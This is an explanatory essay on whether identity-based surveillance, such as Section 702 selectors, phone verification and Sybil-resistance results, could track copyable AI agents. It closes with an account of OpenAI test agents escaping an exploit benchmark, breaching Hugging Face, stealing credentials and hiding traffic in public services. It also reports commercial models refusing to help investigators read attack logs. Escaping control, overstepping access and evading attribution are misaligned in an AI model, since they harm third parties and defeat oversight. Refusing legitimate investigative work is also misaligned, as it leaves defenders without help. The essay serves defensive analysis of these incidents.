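# Identity-based surveillance and AI adversaries without a fixed physical identity

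## What is identity-based surveillance, and what is an AI adversary without a body?

Identity-based surveillance means finding and following people through identifiers such as names, faces, fingerprints, passport numbers, phone numbers, email addresses, bank cards, and the place where a phone is kept overnight. Police forces, border services and intelligence agencies rely on it. An investigator uses one identifier to obtain records, searches those records for more identifiers, and gradually builds a file on one person. The method assumes that the identifiers belong to a person with a single body, who can be in only one place at a time and cannot switch to another body.

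An artificial intelligence (AI) acting as an adversary would not fit that assumption. "Adversary" here means a system doing something that a security service wants to stop, such as breaking into networks, whether or not a person told it to. Software can run as many copies at once, on machines in several countries, and act through accounts it can abandon. Little has been published directly on how much of existing surveillance would still work against such an adversary, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, and some of the argument has to be inference.

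### How a selector works

The basic tool is the selector, an identifier such as a phone number or email address that an agency uses to pick one target's communications out of a larger flow. The US government has described one selector programme in unusual detail, the one run under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added the section in 2008 to let the government compel communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's categories and procedures each year, but not individual targets. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, lists four approved categories: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. Hackers have no separate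 category and may fall under any of the four. The section lapsed in June 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), though the National Security Agency (NSA) can keep operating under it until March 2027.

In the procedure that NSA (2014) describes, an analyst starts by identifying a particular foreigner abroad who has, or is likely to communicate, information in an approved category. The first lead might be a tip that a certain man raises money for a terrorist group. The analyst then works out how, when, where and with whom the man communicates, and looks for a unique identifier that he uses. A selector in this programme has to be a specific communications identifier, so the man's email address can be used but a word such as "bomb" cannot.

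Before collection starts, the analyst must verify that the address is the man's and that he is neither a "U.S. person" (broadly, a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation) nor inside the United States. It is not enough for this to be more likely than not. If the evidence about his location conflicts, the analyst must resolve the conflict first. The analyst writes down the reasons, and two senior analysts review them. If they approve, the agency "tasks" the selector, which requires a company to forward the associated communications.

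The government collects those communications in two ways. In one, the FBI gives the selector to a service provider, which supplies the messages to and from it. In the other, providers help the NSA intercept traffic on the network. Interception used to include messages that only mentioned a selector in their text. The NSA stopped this in 2017 and, as PCLOB notes, Congress banned it outright in 2024, so both methods now collect only messages that a selector's user sends or receives.

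The collected messages show who wrote to the man and whom he answered, and they may contain a second address or a phone number. Analysts search the stored material for such connections. Each new identifier needs its own targeting decision before the NSA may task it, even if its owner is already a target. Analysts must also sample what each selector brings in, shortly after tasking and at least once a year. If the address belongs to somebody else, the NSA drops it. If the man has entered the United States, the NSA must as a rule drop all his selectors.

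The number of surveillance targets that the US government reports each year depends partly on linking, which means establishing that two accounts, sessions or events belong to the same actor. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives an estimate of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. The agencies count each selector as a separate target until they have information that links several selectors to one user, and then they count those selectors as one target. The true number of people and groups is therefore probably lower than the published figure. Under the same rule, an adversary with a thousand unlinked accounts would count as a thousand targets.

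ODNI explains that a single person may well have ten search terms attached to them, such as a name, a passport number, a phone number and several email addresses. Linking these records can also clear people. In ODNI's example, a woman's name, biography and travel resemble a terrorist's, but a search of the collected data shows that she is a different person.

According to PCLOB, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information that the NSA had reported. This figure measures how much the brief relies on Section 702, but it doesn't show how many of those articles the agencies could have written from other sources.

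### Strong and weak selectors

All this requires an address to start from, which an agency sometimes lacks. Slides that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe XKeyscore, a system for searching raw internet traffic that doesn't always need one. The NSA could store the content of this traffic for only three to five days, and the data about who contacted whom for up to thirty. Analysts could search it with "strong selectors" such as email addresses, or with "soft selectors", which include keywords in the body of a message. They could also look for patterns with no name attached, such as somebody writing German in Pakistan or everybody in one country who uses a particular encryption program.

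The reason given in the slides is that much of what people do on the web is anonymous, so a search by address will never find it. But a language or search pattern fits many people, most of them of no interest, and a broad query can match more than the system can send back. An analyst would therefore use a weak selector to find something worth reading, hope to find an address in it, and continue from there in the usual way. The slides are old, and the NSA disputed press accounts of how freely its analysts could search, so the slides are poor evidence of what the agency can do today. The distinction between strong and weak selectors still holds, however. A strong selector points to a user, while a weak one describes behaviour, and a program can display that behaviour as well as a person can. From here on, "selector" alone means a strong selector.

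### What identity intelligence needs

*Three Pillars of Identity Intelligence* (Ballard, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives a historical account of why an address can lead to a person. Lara Ballard, a former privacy and intelligence oversight officer at the Department of Homeland Security, argues that identity intelligence (roughly, establishing who somebody is when they want to stay anonymous) has three prerequisites, none of which existed before the twentieth century. The first is at least one reliable, unchanging attribute that travels with the individual. The second is a way to retrieve information by that attribute. The third is an administrative state with professional, honest officials who collect and use the records consistently. She holds that if any one of these falls short, the whole activity does too.

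Her best case is the contest between body measurements and fingerprints. In 1882 Alphonse Bertillon, working for the French police, began to identify repeat offenders by eleven measurements, including height, head width and the length of the little finger. The method spread to the United States, Canada, Argentina, Bengal and Britain, and in 1898 an international conference in Rome adopted it for tracking anarchists across Europe. But measuring people properly took long training, and police forces and prisons cut corners or introduced their own variants. By 1906 there was no hope of comparing records between countries. The method failed because offices recorded the same attributes differently, and an attribute helps only if offices with no contact with each other record it the same way.

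Fingerprints were easier to take, but cards filed alphabetically by name were nearly useless to a detective who had a print and wanted the name. Two police sub-inspectors in Bengal, Qazi Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, solved this in the 1890s. They sorted each finger's pattern into one of two classes, with whorls in one and loops and arches in the other. Ten fingers with two possibilities each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a record room with 32 cabinets of 32 files had a place for each. An officer could then use an unknown man's ten prints to find the one file to search.

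One of Ballard's examples of the administrative state is the American attempt to register German nationals in 1917. The four-page form called for a photograph and fingerprints, and about 480,000 people registered. The identifiers were good, but the scheme achieved little because the federal government had too few staff to oversee it or use the information it gathered. The records have since turned up in state archives, historical societies and county libraries.

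The three conditions in Ballard's history are a historian's generalisation that nobody has tested as a theory. She discusses AI only as a tool, which may match faces better than a human examiner and already produces pictures of people who do not exist. She does not consider cases where the authorities need to identify an AI. Two of her conditions, retrieval and administration, still carry over to such cases because they concern the state and not its target. The third, an attribute that travels with the individual, is harder to apply.

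### How records confirm one another

An invented suspect shows what that attribute does in practice. Anton Velk buys machine parts for a foreign weapons programme. The first lead is an invoice with an email address on it. The NSA tasks the address, and one of the messages contains a phone number. Location records put the phone in the same flat every night and at a trading company on weekdays. Velk pays for a flight to Washington by card, and the airline's booking holds the card number, the phone number and the number of his passport. At Dulles airport an officer reads the chip in the passport, looks at his face and takes his fingerprints. Ballard describes this ordinary scene at the passport desk: behind it stand dozens of government databases, along with data that airlines and card companies first gathered to combat fraud, and what the officer collects flows back to the intelligence agencies.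 (Once Velk lands, the NSA has to drop his selectors. Electronic surveillance inside the country generally needs an individual court order. Even the law follows the body.)

Any one of these records could point to the wrong person. Velk might have lent the phone, stolen the card or bought the passport. But if the phone reaches the airport in the same hour as the passport, and someone uses the card to buy a coffee beyond the gate, all three records are much less likely to point to the same wrong person. Suppose three independent attributes each fit one person in a thousand. In a city of ten million, each attribute alone fits 10,000 people. All three together fit 10,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.01 people by chance, so a match is almost certainly the right man.

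Real attributes don't identify everyone equally well. Ballard cites computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's 2000 finding that postcode, sex and date of birth alone would single out 87% of people in the United States. But many visa applicants from Pakistan and Afghanistan give 1 January as their birthday, because nobody recorded the real one and the date is easy to remember, so the same three facts are much less useful for identifying them.

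If Velk throws the phone away, the new one will spend its nights in the same flat and call the same people, so an analyst can add it to the file within days. The file remains useful after the loss of any one identifier, as long as the others stay the same long enough for the analyst to link the replacement to them. To escape it, Velk would have to change his home, job, finances and friends all at once, and he would still have the same face and fingerprints at the next border.

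An identity anchor is anything that ties separate observations to one actor because the actor cannot easily change or get rid of it. Velk's fingerprints are a very strong anchor, his circle of contacts is a fairly strong one, and his phone number is hardly one at all. A weak anchor can still be an excellent selector. Velk's phone number picks his calls out of millions, but it leads to him for more than a few weeks only because other anchors, which change more slowly, still identify him.

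### Weights, instances, agents and accounts

For an AI, the question "who is it?" has at least four possible objects.

The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Training adjusts the numbers until the model responds usefully. After that, anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. The file can be copied exactly, and copying it leaves the original in place. The weights largely determine what the system can do and how it tends to do it, so they are the closest thing it has to a character. But the file does nothing until it is run, and unconnected organisations may run the same weights for opposite purposes, especially if the developer has published them. Knowing which weights were used in an attack may therefore narrow an investigator's search without identifying who was responsible.

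An instance is one running copy of a model. It has its own task and its own context, which is the text it works from, including instructions, earlier messages and results so far. Thousands of instances can run from one model file at once. They all have the same skills, but none has access to what another has processed unless something passes the information on. An instance may run for seconds or days, and ending it need not interrupt the work if a new instance can read the notes it left.

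An agent is an instance connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a means of payment, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The model produces a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model produces the next request. If one instance stops and another takes over its notes and passwords, it is largely a matter of convention whether to call the second the same agent or a new one. There is no continuous body to settle the question, as there is with people.

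An account is a registration with a service, consisting of a username, a password or key, and any proof of identity the service requires. A mail company or bank can often see only the account. An agent can hold many accounts or share one with many other agents. How easily agents can replace an account varies considerably between services.

Suppose that two unconnected groups each start 150 instances of the same model, and that the 300 instances, each with tools, work through 40 accounts. An investigator could correctly count one adversary by weights, 300 by instances or agents, 40 by accounts, or two by purposes. Velk may own several phones, but his skills, memory, intentions and location all come with one body, so an investigator who finds any one of these has found the rest.

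No candidate fully meets Ballard's first condition. Weights last and go with the AI from machine to machine, but every copy has the same ones, and an outsider who sees only messages and log-ins cannot inspect them. An instance's context is unique to it, but disappears when the instance stops unless something has stored it. Accounts are visible and distinct, but the agent can abandon them. Every instance still runs on particular chips in a particular building. "Without a body" means only that no one machine is the AI's own in the way that Velk's hands are his.

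### With and without a human behind it

How much this matters depends first on whether a person is giving the orders. Attribution means establishing which system, and which responsible person or organisation, is behind an action. If Velk replaces his clerks with AI agents that write to suppliers on his behalf, the analyst has more accounts and correspondence to examine, and loses the clerks, who might have talked. But Velk still pays for the computing, logs in from somewhere, and has a flat and a passport, so the old method takes more steps but still leads to him. ODNI defines a target as the person, group or foreign power that uses a selector, so a state that sends out AI agents remains the target even when software writes the messages.

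An AI that acts on no one's instructions offers no such destination. It might have slipped out of its operators' control, or still be running on their machines while they believe it is doing something else. Following its identifiers would still lead to people: the developer that trained it, the owner of a computer it has taken over, the customer whose password it used. None of them gave the order, and some are victims. They may hold logs, or be able to switch a machine off, so finding them is worth the effort. What they cannot supply is what investigators hope to get from arresting a conspirator, namely the plan and the whereabouts of the others. (Whether surveillance law permits the targeting of something that is not a "person" is a separate matter.)

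Many cases would fall in between. For example, someone might give an agent a broad goal, which it then pursues by means they never ordered and might have forbidden. Attributing the activity to that person would be correct, and would also stop the agent if it still responds to their commands. The same log-ins and payments could fit any of these situations. Investigators would reasonably look for a human first, since that is the familiar case and the one their tools are built for. If they guess wrong, they may spend the first days investigating the owner of a hijacked computer while other copies of the agent keep running elsewhere.

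## What fails when identities can be copied and thrown away?

Anton Velk's file relied on five facts about him that nobody had to check. He had one body, and nobody else acted through it. He could be in only one place at a time. His identifiers lasted for months or years and were troublesome to replace. If the police had arrested him, his part in the business would have stopped. An AI that runs as many copies can lack all five, though not always completely, and some of them were already unreliable for people.

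Most of the argument here is inferred from how software works, because there are few cases to learn from. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) come closest to profiling such an adversary in *Signals in the Noise*. They apply a framework that security analysts use for describing hackers to the case of an AI agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources by itself. In June 2026 they judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities such an agent would need, but were rapidly getting closer. They had no confirmed case to test the profile against.

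### Five assumptions that copying breaks

Once an analyst has linked two selectors to Velk, anything learned about the user of one applies to the user of the other. The same isn't true of two AI accounts that run on the same weights, because unconnected people may be running them. Accounts that run on different weights may also be part of one plan. An analyst who groups accounts by their weights can therefore merge strangers into one suspect or split one adversary into dozens. An intercepted message may also reveal less. Velk knows the whole scheme, so he may let some of it slip in an email to a supplier. An AI instance whose context contains only the job of asking for a price can't reveal the rest of the scheme.

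Investigators ordinarily use location in two ways. They use it to detect impostors, since a log-in from Oslo ten minutes after one from Lagos suggests that somebody has stolen a password. They also use it to check records against one another, as when Velk's phone, passport and bank card all turned up at the airport in the same hour. Neither method works well on an agent with copies in several countries. Both log-ins may be genuine, and the agent's email address, card number and server have no reason to appear together except where the software uses them together. The calculation that singled out one man among ten million also assumed three independent facts about a person, and that assumption doesn't hold when one program filled in all three entries.

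Velk keeps his phone because his contacts know the number and changing it is a nuisance. Software has fewer reasons to keep an identifier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to an AI model and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns. Its human operators can replace its AI access keys and relay server while the program keeps running on the victim's phone. Whoever built it evidently expected defenders to block its identifiers.

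People could easily replace their online identities before capable AI existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) contrasted ordinary life, where getting a new identity may require help from a government and a plastic surgeon, with the internet, where it takes a few keystrokes. Using the new identity still took work, because someone had to register the account, remember its story and answer its messages. Copies of a model can do that work in parallel.

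Arresting Velk removes his skills, memory and contacts from the scheme, and his replacement has to learn the trade. But if an investigator stops one running instance of an AI, another copy can take over its notes with no loss of skill. To end the activity, the investigator must stop every copy or take away something they all need. This could be easier than breaking up a gang if every copy runs on one company's machines, because the company can switch them all off together.

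### How long a selector has to live

How much the short life of an account matters depends on how fast the watchers are. Suppose that somebody uses an identifier for a time L, and that an agency needs a time D, counted from its first use, to find it and put it under watch. The share of its life that the agency observes is then

max(0, 1 − D/L)

where "max" only keeps the answer from falling below zero. With D at three days, a phone that its owner keeps for two years (730 days) gives 1 − 3/730, or about 99.6%. An account that lasts six hours, a quarter of a day, gives 1 − 3/0.25 = −11, which counts as zero. Its user has abandoned it almost three days before the watch begins. These numbers are illustrative, and the three days in particular are an invented figure.

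| Identifier in use for | Share observed if D is 3 days | Share observed if D is 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 30 days | 90% | 99.6% |
| 6 days | 50% | 97.9% |
| 1 day | 0% | 87.5% |
| 6 hours | 0% | 50% |

Faster work would help a great deal, but some of the delay is deliberate. Under Section 702, an analyst has to verify who uses each new selector and where that user is, and two senior analysts have to review the decision. These checks protect people who have nothing to do with the target. To cut D to three hours, an agency would probably have to automate the checks or drop some of them.

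The number of accounts adds to the problem. If a group of agents keeps 40 accounts running and replaces each one after six hours, it uses 160 new accounts a day, or 58,400 a year. That is about a sixth of ODNI's estimate of targets for the whole Section 702 programme in 2025, and an analyst and two reviewers would have to look at each account.

The formula underestimates surveillance in two ways. First, it counts only live observation, while a provider's logs may let an investigator read an account's history after its user has dropped it. This can help solve a case, though it comes too late to prevent anything. Second, it treats each identifier as a fresh discovery. When Velk changes his phone, the analyst finds the new number through his flat and his friends, so D is shorter the second time. The same would happen with an agent if something tied its next account to its last, and then even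 a six-hour account might come under watch within minutes. It therefore makes most sense to apply the formula to whatever the adversary keeps longest. An agent might use a hundred mail accounts but pay for everything from one wallet for sixty days. If D is three days, the wallet would be under watch for 95% of that time.

### Why a service cannot be sure how many users it has

It is therefore important to know whether two identities belong to one actor. In 2002 John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, proved that people can establish little about this from messages alone. His paper *The Sybil Attack* named the trick of creating many identities so that one actor can pose as many. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which may keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single dishonest stranger can destroy it. This protection fails if one machine is posing as all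 the strangers.

His setting deliberately favours the defence. Participants, which he calls entities, communicate only by sending messages over a shared network. Every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and any two entities can communicate privately using encryption. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one can do anything its computing resources allow. An entity checking identities has no physical knowledge of the others and no trusted authority to ask. It can test newcomers itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

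Two identities can directly prove that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit or storing two large files at once. But participants have different amounts of computing power and storage, so a dishonest entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system admits can pass as ρ participants. For example, if an old phone can solve a puzzle in a minute, a machine a thousand times as powerful can solve a thousand such puzzles in the same minute.

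The test also has to reach everybody at the same time. Otherwise one entity can pass under one name, free up its computer and return under another, as often as it likes. A storage test is a partial exception, because the checker can keep asking for pieces of the stored file. However, each member then has to use most of its disk space to prove that it exists.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't fix the scheme. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, one dishonest machine with the resources of four weak ones can get three identities through the entry test, and those three can then vouch for any number of others. Even the weakest machine can gain extra identities if the honest members don't coordinate their checks. If there are 3,000 honest members, it can show a different identity to each group of three and end up with 1,000 identities.

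Douceur concludes that, without an authority, a system is safe from Sybil attacks only if three conditions hold. All participants must have nearly identical resources, they must check all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. He considers this unrealistic for any large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later review of 90 papers, found no general solution, and the most common proposal was still some kind of resource test.

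A service that enforces a ban or a watchlist but sees only sign-ups and messages can therefore never be certain that a new customer is not one it banned yesterday. This result rules out certainty against a careful opponent, but the service may still catch a careless one. The result seems to fit a copyable AI better than a person. The entities in Douceur's model are limited by computing power, storage and bandwidth, as a set of AI instances would be, whereas a person who tries to register fifty times usually loses patience before reaching those limits.

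A trusted authority can prevent one entity from holding many identities by vouching for only one per entity. Douceur notes that some designers rely on such an authority without saying so. For example, a network that names each computer by its internet address depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and a system that identifies machines by keys built into their hardware depends on the agency behind those keys. He warns that a seemingly unrelated change to a mechanism like these can undermine the systems that rely on it. Most online platforms today rely on phone companies as the authority.

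### What a verified account costs

Before a new user can open an account, most platforms text a code to their phone. This check is useful only if phone numbers are hard to get in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to measure whether they are. The index records daily what vendors charge to receive such a code on a customer's behalf, for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The vendors run "farms" with thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers.

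The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI and Amazon Web Services among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications, so the trade extends to companies that supply AI models and computing.

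Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post, which is fair for most countries. At average prices, verifying the 58,400 accounts in the earlier example would cost about $15,000 a year with American numbers and about $290,000 with Japanese ones, a difference that would matter to a small fraudster but hardly to a state.

However, verifying a fake account is less reliable than the list price suggests. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider, or nearly five attempts per account on average, and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that shows where they came from, and many platforms now block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier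 is much harder to distinguish from a real customer's. The index also covers only the price of the text message, and a bank may require documents as well.

Governments can affect these prices. The University of Cambridge attributes high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. After Russia banned registrations by third parties, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025. But they kept selling numbers from other countries, and on most platforms an account registered in one country works in another. Telegram and WhatsApp differ because other users can see the number and therefore its country. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns needed local numbers. Laws can therefore still make phone numbers scarce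 when buyers can't use foreign ones.

### Who pays when identities are free

A service that cannot tell returning cheats from real newcomers must still decide how to treat them. Friedman and Resnick studied this choice with a game. Members of a large population meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets one point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the victim loses one. Every player can look up any identifier's full history. After each round, new players replace a fixed share of the population. A player may drop an identifier without penalty and return under a new one, and nobody can tell that player from a real newcomer.

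When identifiers are permanent, the threat of being cheated in the next round is enough to keep every player honest. When identifiers can be replaced freely, a player can cheat, keep the gain, and return under a new identifier to escape punishment. The players could agree to end all cooperation permanently after any cheating, but then one malicious member or one accidental mistake would ruin the whole community. The arrangement that survives such accidents is what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", in which established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept it. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, because a cheat who returned under a new identifier would be treated as a newcomer again.

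When a newcomer pays dues, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 and the veteran gets 2 instead of 1, so together they lose one point. If few players leave each round, veterans need to demand dues in about half of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then loses one point on average, which equals what a cheat stands to gain, and the community loses about half a point for every player who joins. The exact loss is 1/(2 − α) points per player, where α is the share of players who leave each round. With α at 0.1, players stay ten rounds on average and forgo about 5% of what full cooperation would give them. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where fewer than 30% of the players leave each round and players occasionally make mistakes.

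The five per cent figure is low because cheating in that game brings only one extra point. Dues have to match what a cheat can gain. If a single message from a new account could let an intruder into a company's network, deterring the intruder would take far higher dues than an honest newcomer would accept.

On this analysis, a ban only makes a user go through whatever it takes to become an accepted member again. When new identities are free, a list of bad ones does little by itself, so the service has to favour identities with a good history. This puts honest people without such a history at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick mention an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members. A girl who said she was 15 had deceived the group for months. Afterwards, the members agreed to give a coordinator information proving that they were parents of premature babies,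 and the suspicious atmosphere put some newcomers off.

Charging for each identity avoids mistreating newcomers but excludes people who can't pay. In one of the paper's examples, wealthy players feel the loss of a given sum a hundredth as much as poor ones do, so a fee large enough to keep the wealthy honest shuts out the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Encryption keeps the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym it has certified. This scheme works if somebody can count the applicants, which is hard to do with copies of a program.

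Their players are also more like people than an AI needs to be, since each has one identifier at a time and loses something by going through a bad first round. Many real services make newcomers wait instead, which is easy for software because no instance has to run while an account gets older. The game also leaves out theft, so a cheat can throw an identifier away but cannot take over a veteran's.

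### The market for AI accounts

A stolen account has already met the requirements that a new account faces, and accounts with AI companies have become worth stealing. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were getting anonymous access to premium AI models by automating registration, abusing free trials and using software that cycles through accounts. Its next report, in September, found that both buyers and sellers of AI accounts had increased during 2026 and that the average advertised price had more than doubled, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. SecurityBrief lists Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the accounts in demand.

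Companies that sell protection against such fraud report the same trend, though they have a commercial interest in doing so. Kasada (2026) counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold per day in the first quarter of 2026 on the criminal marketplaces it monitors, up from six per day three months earlier, while supply hardly changed. The jump could partly reflect how Kasada counts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who use fake sign-ups and hijacked accounts to offer access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price.

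The rise in price matters because an account is disposable only if losing it doesn't hinder its user. That is true of a ten-cent social media account, but it may become less true of a paid account with a leading AI company, particularly if sign-up gets harder. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. This check ties the account to a physical person again, at least on the day it opens. It also gives attackers a reason to steal accounts that have already passed.

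Theft creates a different problem from disposal because, as Biometric Update puts it, theft shifts both the cost and the attribution to the legitimate holder. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had a key to its model provider stolen by an attacker, who used it for about three weeks. METR valued the credits used at about $600,000. An investigator who took three days to start could in principle have watched the key for 86% of that time, but the account would have been in METR's name.

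Google also described an attacker, probably after money, who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The software changed its internet addresses without anyone intervening. A person started the campaign, and the six hours cover the whole operation, not how long any one account lasted. But an operation can evidently finish before a three-day targeting process has really begun.

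### Burner phones, false papers and clean records

A detective might reply that none of this is new. Drug dealers change their phones every few weeks, spies travel on false passports, and terrorist groups look for recruits with no police record. The customers in the Cambridge study, scammers and propagandists, were buying accounts in bulk before AI agents were useful. Security services have learned to cope with all of these groups.

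The detective is right about numbers, speed and price, and the difference is one of degree. If D is three days, someone who changes phones every week is already watched only 57% of the time. Human effort used to limit such tricks. Douceur begins his paper with a line from Judith Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, which reports the claim that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". AI agents supply more time and energy. That could overwhelm a procedure designed for the number of identities people could create themselves, but it doesn't make each identity any harder to investigate.

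Human groups can survive an arrest too, so the difference from AI is partly one of degree. A gang or a spy service is one adversary with many bodies, and it carries on when the police catch one member, but the loss sets it back. A new bomb-maker needs training, may be worse at the job and may talk. A new AI instance started from the same weights is immediately as capable as the last one. Groups also run out of recruits with clean records, because each recruit has only one to lose, while a new instance has no record at all.

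Human and AI adversaries differ in kind in what remains after they discard an identifier. A man with a burner phone still sleeps somewhere. A false passport has to carry a photograph that resembles its bearer, and his fingerprints stay the same under any name. A recruit with no police record still has a face, a school and a family. These tricks all put a new identifier on top of something the person cannot change, and good detective work consists largely of finding what is underneath. A border officer who spots the false passport can keep the fingerprints for next time, but a mail company that closes an AI agent's account may keep only a username that nobody will use again.

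An agent may leave other traces, such as a payment or a server it keeps using, but none is inherently tied to it, and its next account can leave different ones. An investigation can still succeed if somebody like Velk directs the agent, because his own anchors remain. If nobody directs the AI, the analyst must find something that the copies themselves keep using.

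## How were AI agents identified in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, investigators at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, had to identify an intruder that had spent a weekend inside the company's internal systems. Within days, staff knew that the intruder was software and had a list of more than 17,000 actions it had taken, but they didn't know whose software it was. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, identified the agents as its own. It had been testing them and hadn't realised that they had got out.

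### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face uses AI models to pick out the security alerts that deserve attention, and the first sign of the break-in was several of these alerts taken together. In late July the company released a detailed timeline, which the IT firm noze summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them enough weight, so they were not connected until late in the attack. The agents got in on Saturday 11 July, and staff cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

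The agents had been using a third party's sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) as a base, and Hugging Face's staff recovered logs from it while shutting them out. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of how it matched these logs against its own platform's records. The staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

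The agents' daily totals were 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 actions. They averaged about 160 actions an hour over four and a half days, and more than five a minute on 11 July, the busiest day. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably know very little about the first two days if the agents hadn't left their logs where its staff could reach them.

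There were too many actions to read by hand in a reasonable time. The staff first tried commercial AI models, but these refused because the material contained real attack commands and their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own hardware, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. The agents had also scrambled much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the staff found after working out how to decode the scrambled data.

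The agents passed commands and results through ordinary public web services, such as sites for sharing snippets of text, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself, so they had no server of their own for an investigator to find. One of these services issues temporary web addresses, and the agents used more than a hundred of them once each. The services have many honest users and a good reputation, so traffic to them doesn't set off the alarms that traffic to a known criminal website would.

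Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the breach to an "autonomous agent framework" running across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and apparently built on a tool for security research. At that point, the company didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it was open-weight or came from a company that sells access, and it named no operator. Hugging Face had also reported the breach to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

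The staff already had the log of more than 17,000 events when they wrote this. From that nearly complete record of the intruder's behaviour, they had worked out what kind of thing it was, but not yet who owned it.

### Identifiers that led to bystanders

The agents left identifiers behind, but many belonged to other people. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, one agent found login keys for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. The outside sandbox was part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. From 9 to 13 July, the agents also kept files on a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", in the account of a user whose key had leaked onto the internet.

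OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that the agents got into a total of four accounts on four other services during the incident. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. An analyst who used the accounts as selectors would have started with people whose only mistake was leaving a key or an application exposed.

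### The records that made the link

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests involving logins and permissions on its internal network. Staff traced the requests to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. They had not yet found any link to Hugging Face. The alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, although OpenAI says the agents' activity that triggered it, which targeted OpenAI's own systems, played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

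The investigation led to the Organization 1 account, whose files included credentials (keys and passwords that let a program log in) for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them, and this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced the exchange together from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

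The two companies then found two more matches. Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of the OpenAI server that supplied the agents with software packages, as well as the same Organization 1 storage account. The credentials alone had shown only that both companies might be dealing with the same thief, since thieves can share stolen keys. Once the server name and storage account also matched, coincidence was no longer a serious explanation. OpenAI announced the next day that the agents were its own.

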